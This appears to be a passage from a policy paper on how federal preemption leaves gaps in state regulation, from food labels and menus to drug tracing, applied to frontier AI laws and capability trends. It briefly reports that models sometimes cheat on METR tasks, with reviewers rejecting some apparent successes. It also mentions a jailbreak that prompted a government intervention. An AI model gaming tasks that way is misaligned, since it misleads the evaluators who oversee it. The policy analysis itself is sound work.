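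In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit held this exclusion unlawful because a substance can be present in amounts that a given test misses. But the court refused to order labels on all refined foods. The act lets the department set a minimum amount of modified material, and the department could use that power to exempt some of these foods again. The plaintiffs, a group of grocers and campaigners, have asked for the exclusion to end on January 1, 2028, and the government has not opposed that date. If the court adopts it, these foods will have gone 137 months without a labeling requirement.

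The federal label is also weaker in form. Vermont required words, but federal law lets the manufacturer choose words, a symbol or a digital link, usually a QR code that shoppers scan with a phone. Congress had doubts about the links and ordered a study. Based on the study, the department concluded that shoppers would not have sufficient access to the information in ordinary conditions. It then had to provide "additional and comparable options". It added a text-message service but left the QR code as it was, arguing that it had no power to remove an option Congress had written into the act.

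A district court held both options unlawful in 2022 but left them in use, partly to avoid disrupting the food industry. The Ninth Circuit told the district court to strike them down for the future. Companies could therefore comply for almost four years by using a type of label that the department itself had found inadequate.

The federal law also bars states from requiring GMO labels on some products that need no federal label. The National Provisioner's *Congress passes federal GMO labeling law* lists seed, restaurant food, animal feed and pet food. Vermont had exempted restaurant meals, so it lost no labeling requirement for them, but no state can now create one.

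The federal duty and the wider bar on state rules also differ in the techniques they cover. The duty applies to food modified through "in vitro recombinant" DNA techniques, while the bar refers to genetic engineering in general. One commenter worried that the federal definition would leave out gene editing. The department replied that the bar extends beyond the foods it defines as bioengineered, though it has not ruled on which newer techniques fall outside the definition. A food made with a technique outside the definition would need no federal label, and states could not require one either. The same difference in wording helped the department in court, where the judges let it insist on the word "bioengineered" instead of the more familiar "GMO".

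Enforcement is light. The act prohibits knowingly failing to label a food, and the department can audit a company's records and publish a summary. But the act sets no fine and does not allow recalls.

This case involves baseline lock-in as well as a coverage gap, because the federal rule is weaker than Vermont's on coverage, form and penalties, and states may not exceed it. The federal law does have the advantage of applying to the whole country, while Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people.

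### Laws that waited for other states

Vermont's law was the only one of its kind in force in July 2016, although Connecticut and Maine had also passed labelling laws. Connecticut's 2013 law would take effect only after four other states had enacted similar ones. At least one of the four had to border Connecticut, and the northeastern states among them had to have a combined population of more than 20 million. Maine's law, signed in 2014, would take effect only once five contiguous states, including Maine, had similar laws. Because Maine borders only New Hampshire, New Hampshire's legislature alone could keep Maine's law from taking effect.

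These clauses are the reverse of a sunset-on-preemption clause, since action by other governments would have started the state law instead of ending it. A small state might want one so that its food companies do not bear the cost of labelling alone. Neither law had taken effect when Congress acted, so companies had no duties under either one, and neither state had a coverage gap. But waiting weakened the states' position, because Congress had only one working law to displace even though three legislatures had voted for labels.

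### How California lost its menu law

In 2008 New York became the first US city to make restaurant chains post calorie counts, according to Fortune (2017). California followed that September with *Senate Bill No. 1420* (California Legislature, 2008), which covered chains with at least 20 outlets in the state. From July 2009 a chain could either put calories on its menus or offer a brochure that also listed carbohydrates, saturated fat and sodium. From January 2011 calories had to be on the menus and indoor menu boards.

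Before that second stage began, Congress passed the federal health law of March 23, 2010. It required calorie counts from chains with 20 or more locations nationwide and displaced state and local rules that were not identical. It was unclear when either part took effect. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought that both the displacement and the main federal duties had begun on enactment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Answers Questions on When and How to Comply* (2010), a law firm's alert, reports that Massachusetts and Davidson County in Tennessee repealed their menu laws, while Philadelphia kept enforcing its own.

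The FDA soon withdrew its draft guidance on how chains should comply, according to *FDA Announces Withdrawal of Draft Guidance* (Matthees, 2011). It kept the companion document on state and local laws until February 2015, when it withdrew that too with its *Guidance for Industry* (2015). Until December 2014, states had official advice about their displaced rules, but chains had no final federal rule to follow.

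California's inspectors could not stop enforcing the state law because, in the state health department's view, only an appeals court can excuse an agency from enforcing a statute on grounds of preemption. An addendum to the California Conference of Directors of Environmental Health's *California Menu Labeling Guidelines* (2010) set out a compromise by local regulators. It recommended that inspectors educate restaurants for six months from January 2011 and cite only those that offered no nutritional information. Restaurants therefore faced almost no penalties when the second stage of the law began.

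The California Legislature's *SB 20* (2011), which the governor approved on October 2, repeals the old menu section and adds a new one requiring chains to follow the federal rules. The new section becomes operative "only on and after the compliance date" in the federal regulation, but the repeal has no such condition. Under California's usual rule for new statutes, the repeal took effect on January 1, 2012, while the new section did not become operative until May 7, 2018.

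This may have been a drafting mistake. A California Assembly floor analysis dated August 31 describes all the bill's provisions as delayed until the federal compliance date. If the repeal had been delayed too, the state's own text would have left no gap. But the final version delays only "this section", meaning the new one. Legislators amended the bill again on September 2, so either the wording changed or the analyst had misread it.

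Nobody seems to have expected a long wait for federal rules. The California Restaurant Association's *Menu Labeling Provisions* describes an industry in a "holding pattern" until federal guidelines due in late 2011. When the federal date kept slipping, California had no state menu labeling rule to fall back on, whereas it had never repealed its vehicle standards.

The repeal's effect depends on when federal law displaced the state rule. If the FDA was right in 2010, the rule was already unenforceable and the repeal changed little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FDA Extends Menu Labeling Compliance Date* (2015) argues that displacement began by December 1, 2015, when the federal regulation formally took effect. On that view, California could have kept its law for almost four more years.

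| Duty | Federal law enacted | State duty ended | Federal compliance required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont label, foods with detectable modified material | July 29, 2016 | July 29, 2016 | January 1, 2022 | 65 months |
| Vermont label, highly refined foods | July 29, 2016 | July 29, 2016 | January 1, 2028, if the court adopts that date | 137 months |
| California menus, counting from the repeal | March 23, 2010 | January 1, 2012 | May 7, 2018 | 76 months |
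| California menus, if displacement was immediate | March 23, 2010 | March 23, 2010 | May 7, 2018 | 97 months |
| California menus, if the state had kept its law until December 2015 | March 23, 2010 | December 1, 2015 | May 7, 2018 | 29 months |

The menu case did not end in lock-in. The federal rule counts a chain's outlets nationwide, so it covers more chains than California's did. California also enforces the federal rule, with fines of $50 to $500 for a first violation and up to $2,500 for repeated ones.

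### New York City tries to go first

New York City expanded its calorie rules in 2015 to match the new federal ones. In May 2017 the FDA postponed its compliance date again, and the city decided to enforce its rules anyway. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *What Happens When FDA Delays a Rule?* notes one remaining difference, which is that the city covered chains with 15 or more locations and the FDA only those with 20 or more.

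Trade groups for restaurants, grocers and convenience stores sued in July. The next month the Justice Department asked the judge to block the city, and an FDA spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2017) that the agency planned to write "uniform national standards". According to Steptoe, the trade groups' law firm, the government agreed that federal law displaced the city's rules even before the federal compliance date.

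The city settled and agreed to wait until May 7, 2018 (Law360, *National Association of Convenience Stores et al v. New York City Department*, 2017). The court never ruled on the argument, so it is still unclear whether a local rule can start earlier than a federal rule with the same content. But the threat of losing was enough to keep the city's expanded rules from applying before the federal ones did.

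### Why the federal rules took so long

Writing the rules took much of the time. The Agriculture Department began by posting 30 questions for the public and did not propose a rule until May 2018, less than three months before its deadline. It then had to consider about 14,000 comments. The menu rule took longer, 56 months from the health law to the final text.

More than half of Vermont's gap, 36 of the 65 months, came after the federal rule was final, while companies were given time to comply. Redesigning packages nationwide is slow, so a long lead time was reasonable. The time needed for redesign was a weaker reason for ending Vermont's rule at once, because companies selling there had already had two years to prepare.

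Postponements caused most of the remaining delay for menus. The FDA's *Food Labeling; Nutrition Labeling of Standard Menu Items in Restaurants* (2017) lists them. The original compliance date was December 1, 2015, and the FDA delayed it a year at the request of affected businesses. Congress then barred the FDA from spending money on enforcement until a year after the agency published further guidance, which pushed the date to May 5, 2017. One day before that deadline, the FDA postponed it for another year.

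The FDA postponed the rule partly for practical reasons. The rule covered about 298,600 outlets, and businesses were still asking how to label buffets and how to tell a menu from an advertisement. The FDA also cited President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens. It estimated that the final postponement would save businesses $2 million to $6 million a year, averaged over 20 years, and cost consumers $5 million to $15 million. That would be a net loss, though a small one compared with the rule's estimated net benefit of about $500 million a year.

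Lawsuits did less to delay the federal start dates. The challenge to the food labels began only in July 2020, and its main effect on timing has been to leave the duty to label refined foods unsettled more than six years later.

### Labels that companies used anyway

Companies can label food even when no law requires it, so a gap in the law does not always leave customers without labels. The Congressional Research Service's *Nutrition Labeling of Restaurant Menu and Vending Machine Items* reports that McDonald's, Panera Bread and Starbucks had introduced nutrition labelling nationwide before the FDA's final rule. Their customers in California would have noticed little change when the state requirement ended.

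The three chains that supported a national standard are very large, so they probably accounted for a good share of restaurant meals. But the federal rule covered about 2,130 chains, and these three are weak evidence about the rest. The convenience stores that sued New York City were presumably not eager to post calories.

The evidence is thinner for genetically engineered food. General Mills announced in March 2016 that it would label its products nationwide because of Vermont's law, but the announcement does not show whether those labels stayed on packages until 2022. The federal act may have discouraged voluntary labels at first, because it allows a food to carry a "bioengineered" disclosure only under the department's regulations, which did not exist until December 2018.

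Shoppers who wanted to avoid genetically engineered food could still buy organic products, since the act lets certified organic food carry a "non-GMO" claim. That helped people willing to change what they bought, but it did not identify the modified ingredients in other food. Natural Grocers, a chain of 162 stores that tries not to sell genetically engineered products, told the court that it had to make expensive efforts to identify the highly refined ones itself. Neither the government nor the food industry disputed this. If manufacturers had labelled those products voluntarily, the company would have had much less work.

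## How far frontier AI moves during a regulatory gap

Federal labels came in January 2022, 65 months after Vermont lost its own in July 2016, and still suited most of the food they covered because products such as beet sugar had changed little. Frontier AI models change much faster, so a rule written for today's models may fit their successors badly after a gap of only a year or two.

### Two measures of capability

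Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Most models have results on only some of the tests, so Epoch AI works out how hard each test is from the models with results on several, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the hard ones. This lets readers compare models released years apart, even after newer ones get nearly full marks on the older tests.

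Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before then. The increase sped up when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

A score is hard to interpret by itself, and Epoch AI calls it "an abstract number". Ten points near the top of the scale may not be the same gain in ability as ten points near the bottom. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units like a thermometer's. A general score can also hide a sudden improvement in one dangerous skill.

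The other, more concrete measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled professionals two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

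The length of tasks that frontier AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every four months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information.

METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Most jobs are messier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people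 at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the best recent evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for such noise might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Models also sometimes cheat, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that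 reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that increasing the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was much easier than increasing it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The strongest doubts come from data on how AI companies use their own models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolated METR's measure to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Its comparison implies a horizon of only about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. This gap is a serious concern for predictions of when AI will replace office workers. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a computer can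 easily check whether a break-in worked, and models have improved fastest at tasks that can be checked this way.

### The arithmetic of a gap

The expected change during a gap is the annual rate multiplied by the gap's length in years. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, an 18-month gap gives 14 × 1.5 = 21 points. The table also shows rates of 6 points a year, the rate for earlier models, and 28 points a year, double the recent rate.

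| Period | Length in years | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting gap under the July FRONTIER Act | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Safety-framework gap under the same bill | 1 | 6 | 14 | 28 |
| Illinois's law, from signing to first audit duties | 1.5 | 9 | 21 | 42 |
| Bar on state law in the June 2026 draft | 3 | 18 | 42 | 84 |
| Vermont's food-label gap | 5.4 | 33 | 76 | 152 |

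The Illinois and June draft periods show how much models could change before a new duty begins or while states have to wait, but neither is strictly a coverage gap. Illinois had no earlier audit duty to lose, and the draft's federal duties would have started within the three years.

Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, the best of August 2025, at 150, so a 21-point gain is slightly larger than the difference between them. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126. A 42-point gain over that score gives 168, which is where Epoch AI's trend line stood in mid-November 2026. A 76-point gain would exceed the 48 points that the best models have added since GPT-4.

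The 28-point column is included because progress may have sped up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also covers only one company, and Epoch AI's 14-point rate already includes several months of the faster period, so 28 points is better read as a high case than as a forecast. But the 14-point rate may be too low. Epoch AI's trend predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, and the actual record was at the top of that range.

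### Where extrapolation stops being useful

Epoch AI fitted its trend to 21 months of record-setting models, from September 2024 to June 2026, and projects it only to January 1, 2027. Extending the trend by 18 months assumes that the pace will hold for nearly as long as the period it was fitted to, which is reasonable for a rough estimate. A three-year projection is much longer than that period. The 65-month figure shows only that a gap as long as Vermont's would be longer than any forecast could cover.

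If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months, 512-fold in three years and 78,000-fold in 65 months. A horizon of one 40-hour week would grow to about 900 hours, then about ten working years, then more than 1,500 working years. METR couldn't measure the last of these, because nobody could time a person on a task that long.

Small errors in the growth rate also compound. Metavert puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. That range implies 11-fold to 39-fold growth over 18 months, and 120-fold to 1,500-fold growth over three years.

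Even one-year forecasts have gone wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, soon had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. By March, Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast felt "much too conservative".

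The trend could also break because AI speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the best human ones. If they are right, the change would fall within the June draft's three-year bar. But their forecast relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

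### A new hacking ability in the middle of a session

Senator Cunningham filed SB 3444 in Illinois on February 4, 2026, and the bill went back to the Assignments committee on May 22. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of a leap in its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

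Companies have an interest in making their models sound powerful, so an outside check is valuable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

SB 3444 would have handled Mythos's hacking ability poorly. Its liability shield covered only "critical harms", meaning catastrophes caused with weapons of mass destruction or by a model acting largely on its own. An attack in which a criminal directed Mythos to shut down a power grid would have fit neither description, even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, so victims could have sued under ordinary law. But the bill's safety protocols also centred on critical harms, so a developer could have met its conditions without testing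 for hacking directed by a person.

### How soon other developers catch up

A company can restrict a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards. The time that these open-weight models take to gain a dangerous ability therefore indicates how long only a few companies are likely to have it.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months. Epoch AI scores the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at 157.3 points. OpenAI had passed that level in March, a little over four months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the latest version about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer delay of six to seven months for hacking.

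Seven months after April 2026 is November 2026, but open-weight models may take longer to match Mythos Preview because it was well ahead of the trend. Even so, most of the periods in the table are longer than these delays. If a gap lasts a year, an ability that only one company had at the start may be freely available by the end. A new rule could then require safeguards on future models, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

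Delay therefore does more harm at some times than at others. Defenders need to fix their software in the months before an ability spreads, and governments learn most from incident reports in those same months. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day gap in incident reporting is about as long as the whole delay before hacking ability spreads, though it is much shorter than Vermont's 65 months.

### Three ways a rule goes out of date

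A threshold may no longer cover the models that matter, a list of harms may omit a new one, or a deadline may be too slow for what models can now do. The 10^26 compute threshold and the duty to follow one's own published framework, both found in current state laws, have very different weaknesses on these points.

The compute threshold is most likely to fail in the first way, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of training. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the best model of March 2025. The "A3B" in its name indicates that it uses only about 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model of this size would therefore need more than five quadrillion tokens to reach 10^26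 operations, far more than any developer has reported using.

Matching the leading models of 2025 probably doesn't make a small model capable of causing a catastrophe. But if small models caught up in hacking ability after the same 13-month delay, models far below the threshold would hack as well as Mythos Preview by about May 2027. Illinois's audit duties would not have started by then, and would not apply to those models when they did.

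The threshold is better at covering the leading models, because their developers keep using more computing power. It also doesn't rely on a list of harms that could go out of date, so a model above the threshold counts as a frontier model even if its new skill is one nobody anticipated. But the threshold doesn't help regulators identify which covered models are unusually dangerous. Mythos Preview would presumably have been above it, and so would less capable models released earlier.

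Deadlines affect the threshold mainly when it needs to change. California's Department of Technology will make its first yearly recommendation on the definition by January 2027, but only the legislature can change it. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they will improve by that much between recommendations, before the legislature votes on any change.

The duty to follow a published framework can cover new dangers sooner, because a company can add them to its framework without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, the company crosses that threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they ever did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. California does not include this danger among the incidents developers must report.

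But the company also decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. A state official trying to settle the question would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. California could penalise a company for breaking its framework, but a breach that depended on secret data would be hard to prove. A company under commercial pressure could also rewrite the threshold before reaching it. Only large developers must have a framework, so a small company with a very capable model would not need one.

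Illinois's yearly audits would help with the first problem, but a year is a long time between checks. From August 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI alone released six models that set new records on Epoch AI's index. An annual auditor could be examining safeguards for models the company had already replaced several times.

Whether an incident-reporting deadline is short enough depends on how fast a model can do damage. If an AI agent worked five times as fast as a person, a 40-hour hacking task would take it eight hours. It could attempt 45 such tasks, one after another, during California's 15-day reporting period, or nine during the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. Many copies could also work at once. The 24-hour warning for imminent threats to life helps in the worst cases, but an attack that only steals data or money wouldn't trigger it.

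### Whether states or federal agencies update faster

Supporters of federal preemption can fairly reply that state statutes become outdated too. If the 10^26 threshold turns out to be wrong, California's legislature has to pass a bill to fix it, and other states have to pass their own. A federal agency with the power to write rules could change a single national standard without a vote in Congress. It could also draw on government testers and classified information about threats. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly review of the minimum contents of safety frameworks.

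The federal government can also act quickly against a single company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. Later that month it removed access to Fable and Mythos for all users after the government intervened over a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, an AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would effectively halt new releases. No state responded to a model that fast. But an order to one company doesn't set requirements for others, and it leaves the public without a published standard to check.

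Federal rulemaking has been much slower. The menu rule took 56 months from the health law to the final text, and the food-label rule took 29. Both were new rules, which usually take longer than amendments, but amendments can also be slow. EPA proposed weaker vehicle standards in August 2018 and finished them 20 months later, in April 2020. California's air board responded to the same proposal in five weeks, but it only had to clarify an existing option, a much smaller job than rewriting a national standard.

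This suggests that it matters more whether an agency or a legislature has to make the change than whether the government is state or federal. A state could get much of the same flexibility by giving its own agency the power to adjust the compute threshold. A federal law can also limit what officials may change. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its size thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend its duties to small companies that began to build dangerous models.

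To test whether states or the federal government update their rules faster, one could count the days from the first public evidence that a rule is out of date to the day companies must obey a better one. For hacking, the count would start in April 2026 for both, with Mythos Preview. Another test is how long California's legislature takes to act on the January 2027 recommendation. If Congress passes a law, the natural comparison would be how long it takes before Congress first amends the framework requirements.

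The count should include failed bills and proposed rules that agencies never finish, because counting only successes would make legislation and rulemaking look faster than they are. It should also separate changes that strengthen a rule from those that weaken it. EPA changed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles four times between 2020 and 2026, which is fast for a regulator, but two of those changes weakened or removed the standards.

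## What the cases share, and how the drafting choices compare

Several of the historical gaps lasted more than five years, while a rule for frontier AI can go out of date in one or two years. The table compares what changed each state rule and what followed.

| Case | What changed the state rule | Coverage gap | Did a weaker rule persist? | Did state rules return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana insolvency law, 1867 | Congress | None; the federal act applied | Not known | Yes, in 1878, without a new vote |
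| Health privacy, 1996 | Congress, which set a minimum | None; state laws applied until firms had to obey the federal rule | No | Not needed |
| Credit reports, 1996 and 2003 | Congress | None in 2003, because agencies tied the bar to federal start dates | Yes, on sharing data among affiliates | No; Congress repealed the expiry date |
| Spam, 2003 | Congress | None; the federal law started on time | Yes | No |
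| Privacy exemptions for financial firms | The states themselves | None, strictly, since no state duty ended | Yes, in most states with such laws | Partly, in Montana and Connecticut |
| California's greenhouse gas standards for cars, 2019 | EPA | None; a federal standard applied | Yes, for much of two and a half years | Yes, in 2022, without a new vote |
| Regional power-plant caps, 2015 | Nothing; no comparable federal programme took effect | None | No | Not needed |
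| Swaps, 2000 | Congress | About 12 years without general federal rules, though states had no comparable ones | Yes, until the 2010s | No |
| Georgia mortgage law, 2003 | A federal bank regulator, then the state's parity provision | Yes, for state banks; the end is hard to date | Yes | Probably for banks' subsidiaries, after 2010 |
| Interest on escrow accounts, 2026 | A federal bank regulator | Open since June 2026 | Too early to say | Not so far |
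| Vermont food labels, 2016 | Congress | 65 months, and perhaps 137 for refined foods | Yes | No |
| California menus, 2010 | Congress and the state's own repeal | 76 to 97 months | No | No; the state enforces the federal rule |
| California drug tracing, 2013 | The state's own clause and Congress, on the same day | None, strictly, but federal duties came over six years after the state's deadline | No clear sign | No |

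Food labels, menus and drug tracing had long waits because the state rule ended when Congress acted, or soon after, and the federal duty began years later. There was no gap where a federal rule was ready when the state rule ended, as with spam, or where the state rule stayed in force until the federal duty began, as with health privacy.

Gaps and lock-in can occur separately. The spam law left no gap but has kept a weak standard in place for almost 23 years. California had one of the longest gaps on menus but ended up with a federal rule that covers more restaurants. A clause meant to prevent both problems therefore has to fix the timing to avoid a gap and also test the strength of the federal rule to avoid lock-in.

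State rules returned in full only where their text had stayed on the books and the federal obstacle went away. This happened twice, in Louisiana and California, both times without a legislative vote.

The table can't show how common gaps are, because most of these cases are well-known disputes. A state law that gave way smoothly to a good federal one would have attracted less attention.

### A clause that took effect: California's drug-tracing law

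The closest precedent for SB 3444's clause comes from a 2004 California law on prescription drugs. The law required an electronic record, or e-pedigree, to follow each package from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. Every owner had to add to the record, and violations could cost $5,000 per transaction, according to a presentation by Herold. The state planned to start in 2007 but kept postponing. It eventually settled on a phased start from 2015, with the whole system in force by July 2017.

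California's drug-tracing law had a sunset-on-preemption clause, which the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Changes in Pharmacy Law for 2014* (2014) reproduces. The main tracing sections "shall become inoperative" upon "the effective date of federal legislation" on drug pedigrees or serialization (giving each package its own number). The clause did not require the federal law to be as strict as California's or to bind anyone yet. President Obama signed a federal tracing law on November 27, 2013, and the California sections became inoperative that day.

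Congress phased in the federal duties. The requirement for secure electronic tracing took effect on November 27, 2023, ten years to the day after California's rules ended. FDA then gave eligible manufacturers until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025, according to its *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond Stabilization Period*. In August 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* reports, the agency extended the exemption for small pharmacies to November 2027, which is more than ten years after California's final deadline.

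California had already postponed its own deadline repeatedly and might not have met it either. The federal law also has the advantage of covering the whole country, and the trade publication Healthcare Packaging noted that the federal bill required a lot number and expiry date in each package's code, which California's law did not.

The prospect of a federal law may have discouraged compliance before 2013. Healthcare Packaging observed that repeated delays had led companies to hold off on complying in the hope of another delay or "a federal override", although some companies did run pilot projects, and the pharmacy board thanked them for it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes the general problem that firms may do too little to comply with a costly rule if they expect it to lapse, and a sunset clause gives them one more reason to wait.

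### How much harm the state clauses caused

One way to measure the harm from a state's clause is by what federal law would have left in force without it. For drug tracing, that is almost nothing. The federal bar, in the US Congress' *Uniform national policy* (2016), applied from the day the president signed the act and covered any state tracing requirement "more stringent than, or in addition to" the federal ones. California would have lost its rules that day whatever its own law provided.

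The clause could still have mattered if Congress had later repealed the federal act. A state law that was only preempted would probably have applied again, but whether an "inoperative" one would have was arguable. The pharmacy board removed most of the doubt by planning a bill to repeal the sections.

In Georgia, by contrast, the state caused the entire gap, because only its own parity provision released the state-chartered banks. States also created gaps in protection by exempting financial firms from their privacy laws.

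California's repeal of its menu law caused between 0 and 47 months of that 76-month gap, depending on when federal law displaced the state rule. The California Legislature's *Food facilities* (2011) states an intent to "harmonize" state and federal rules by replacing the state rules with the federal ones, which supports the view that the gap was a drafting mistake.

Vermont had no sunset clause, so the federal act alone caused its gap. Federal law, rather than a state clause, also displaced the state rules on spam and credit reporting. In most of these cases, better state drafting would have changed little while the federal bar lasted. A state sunset clause causes harm of its own when Congress leaves some state duties in force or when the federal law later ends.

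### When a state duty should end

A clause can end a state duty either when Congress acts or when firms must start complying with the matching federal duty. The 2003 changes to credit reporting law support the later date. Federal agencies let each state rule run until the matching federal duty began, which avoided gaps of up to three years.

California's drug clause used the federal law's "effective date" as its trigger. This worked no better than using enactment, because the federal act took effect on signing, while its most important duty was still a decade away.

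Ending the state duty on the federal compliance date can still be too early for some firms. If California's clause had waited until November 27, 2023, small pharmacies would have been free of the state duty that day, with no equivalent federal duty until at least November 2027. A safer clause would release each firm only when the federal duty binds that firm.

Waiting costs firms money because they must keep complying with a state rule that is about to end. This cost should be modest for incident reports and published frameworks. It would have been much higher for drug tracing, where a company might have built a system for California and then rebuilt it to meet federal requirements.

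### How closely the federal rule should match

Under SB 3444, any overlapping federal requirement would have been enough to end the state's rules. California's drug clause was similar. A clause can instead require the federal rule to be at least as strict as the state's, as Washington's recycling law roughly does.

The first federal rule is likely to be weak. Buzbee examined the 2009 climate bill in *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword*. The bill's sponsors needed support from regions and industries that would bear the costs, and they had already agreed to give emission allowances away instead of auctioning them. Buzbee expected more such compromises. A state clause triggered by any overlap with federal law would end the state law when the federal one is likely to be weakest.

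A test of strictness is harder to apply. California's air regulators would have faced this problem if they had needed to weigh a tighter federal average against more generous credits. Comparing one duty at a time is easier. For example, an official can check fairly quickly whether a federal reporting rule covers the same incidents and allows no more time to report them.

Comparing duties separately also lets a law end only those that have a federal match. In California's packaging law, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 12613* makes a state provision inoperative only "to the extent" that it is weaker than the federal rule or requires different information. The federal requirement then becomes part of the state law, so the state can enforce it. But a state rule that required different and better information would lapse too, so an AI law should leave out the word "different".

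The 2011 menu law is also useful as a model because it applies the federal rules to every chain the old state law covered, as well as to those that federal law covers. If Congress wrote good duties for AI developers but applied them only to the largest, a state law could similarly hold smaller frontier developers to the federal standard, unless Congress had barred it.

If a clause ends only the state duties that match federal ones, companies still have to read state and federal law side by side, as hospital chains do under federal health privacy law. This is a continuing expense that grows with the number of states whose remaining duties differ.

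The clause should also name the version of the federal rule it accepts, because the federal government may later weaken that rule. In 2018, federal officials proposed to weaken vehicle standards that California had agreed to accept. But the meaning of a federal rule can change even when its text doesn't. The 2013 drug act bars state licensing rules for wholesalers that are "less stringent than, directly related to, or covered by" the federal ones. The first phrase suggests that the federal rules are a minimum, and the others suggest a maximum. In 2022 the FDA changed its interpretation and proposed to treat the federal licensing standards as both, which would displace California's extra requirements, according to advice to the California State Board of Pharmacy (2022). A state that relies on a federal rule therefore needs staff to watch for new interpretations as well as amendments.

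### Who decides, and whether duties return

An automatic clause takes effect without relying on an official, who might be hostile or timid. California's drug clause also sensibly required the pharmacy board to publish a notice within 90 days of the federal law's enactment, which gave companies a public record of when the state rules had ended. But the notice wrongly listed all of one section as inoperative, although the clause ended only five of that section's subsections.

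California relies on an official finding to handle a related problem in its rules for drug logistics companies. Once federal licensing rules for these companies are issued, *Business and Professions Code section 4161.5* requires the board to "immediately identify" the state rules that conflict with them and act to remove the conflict. State rules that don't conflict stay in force.

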